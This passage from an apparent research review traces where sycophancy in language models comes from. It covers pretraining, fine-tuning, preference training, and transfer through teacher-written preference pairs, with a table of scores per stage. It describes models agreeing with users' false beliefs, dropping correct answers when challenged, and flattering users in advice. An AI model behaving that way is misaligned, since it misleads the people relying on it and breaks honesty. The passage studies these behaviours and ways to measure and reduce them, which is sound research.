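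Annotators may favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shared mistakes should have the most effect when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect models trained on independent annotators' ratings to be less sycophantic, though they have not tested this. If they are right, that is a reason to withhold users' ratings in particular, since users nearly always rate replies to their own messages.

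They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of replies that agree with a false belief. In the example with a one-point gap, a one-point penalty keeps agreement at the starting model's rate of 20%. The correction doesn't reduce the sycophancy the model already had. It also requires reliably detecting agreement, which is difficult when users only hint at their beliefs.

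### Sycophancy before feedback training

The starting model has usually already gone through pretraining, where it learns to predict large amounts of text, and supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers to instructions. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage in three small open models. The table gives the scores in per cent. On the opinion test, 50% means agreeing and disagreeing equally often.

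| Test | Model | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer under pressure | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Shares the user's stated opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
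| Validates the user in personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

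Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly the training data triggered it. Fine-tuning and preference examples triggered it about equally on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. Within the preference data, winning answers triggered it more than losing ones, so preference training favoured it somewhat.

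The results don't rule out human feedback as a cause. Larger commercial models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, so annotators' or users' preferences could have entered through the example answers.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. The researchers tested 13 checkpoints, or saved stages of training, from five model families on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even pretrained models moved towards B, and they moved further if the claim came from a professor than if it came from an unreliable stranger. Later training made the models more certain of their answers but mostly preserved this ranking of sources.

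By contrast, pretrained models mostly kept a correct answer when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every model with later training gave in more often than its pretrained version at the same level of certainty. This increase had begun by the fine-tuning stage. Preference training then made Tülu 3 give in less often, while OLMo 2 gave in more often at each stage.

Yang and colleagues' pretrained models gave in much more often, but the users in that test also offered justifications and citations. Models that treat any claim in the prompt as evidence would probably respond more to those than to a bare objection. The tests also differed in that Yao and colleagues measured a choice among fixed options, not free answers.

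*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), the largest of these studies, supports the view that later training adjusts an existing tendency. Huang and Cai followed 741 checkpoints from 30 model lines. They gave each model a moral verdict as its own first answer and measured how much a user's disagreement changed it. Most models already gave in before post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Between the pretrained and released versions, the effect of an opposing opinion on the rate of changed verdicts typically rose or fell by about 11 percentage points. In one OLMo 3 model, the effect jumped from 24 to 59 points soon after instruction data entered a late phase of pretraining.

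However, a model's post-training mostly determines which questions it gives in on. Two models from the same pretrained base can have similar average scores but give in on different questions. Even after testing one thoroughly, a developer can't assume the results apply to the other.

None of these tests measures manipulation directly. A pretrained model that repeats a user's opinion is continuing a text, and nobody has rewarded it for influencing the user. But later training can amplify this habit, as the 20% and 1% examples show. The habit also means that a model trained without user reactions can be quite sycophantic, so a fair test of withholding should report the starting model's rate of sycophancy.

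### Sycophancy inherited from other models

Preference data can pass on sycophancy even if no person rated the answers and no answer looks sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied a stage of OLMo 3's training that makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. In about half the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred answer and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to drop a correct answer when challenged.

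After this stage, OLMo 3 dropped correct answers 32% of the time, up from 12%. Only 11 examples in the dataset, or 0.004%, involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. Training on the pairs from the two Qwen models alone produced a 35% rate of dropped correct answers. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones, reduced the rate to 0.6%.

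Yang and colleagues found a much smaller increase at the same stage, from 60.5% to 63.8%, in a test with different questions and stronger pressure. The size of the effect therefore depends on the test. But because the prompts and answers were the same, the swapped labels are good evidence that the choice of teacher models caused the change Blank and colleagues measured.

Filtering out up to 60,000 examples that a detection method had linked to sycophancy had only a weak effect, apparently because the signal was spread thinly over the whole dataset. The choice of teachers was a better predictor. Across 15 pairs, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models.

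Swapping the labels is impractical as a remedy because it teaches a model to prefer a much weaker model's answers. The increase was less than half as large when the answers came from many different models and another model judged them. A developer can also measure how often each potential teacher gives in to pressure before using its answers, which requires no user reactions.
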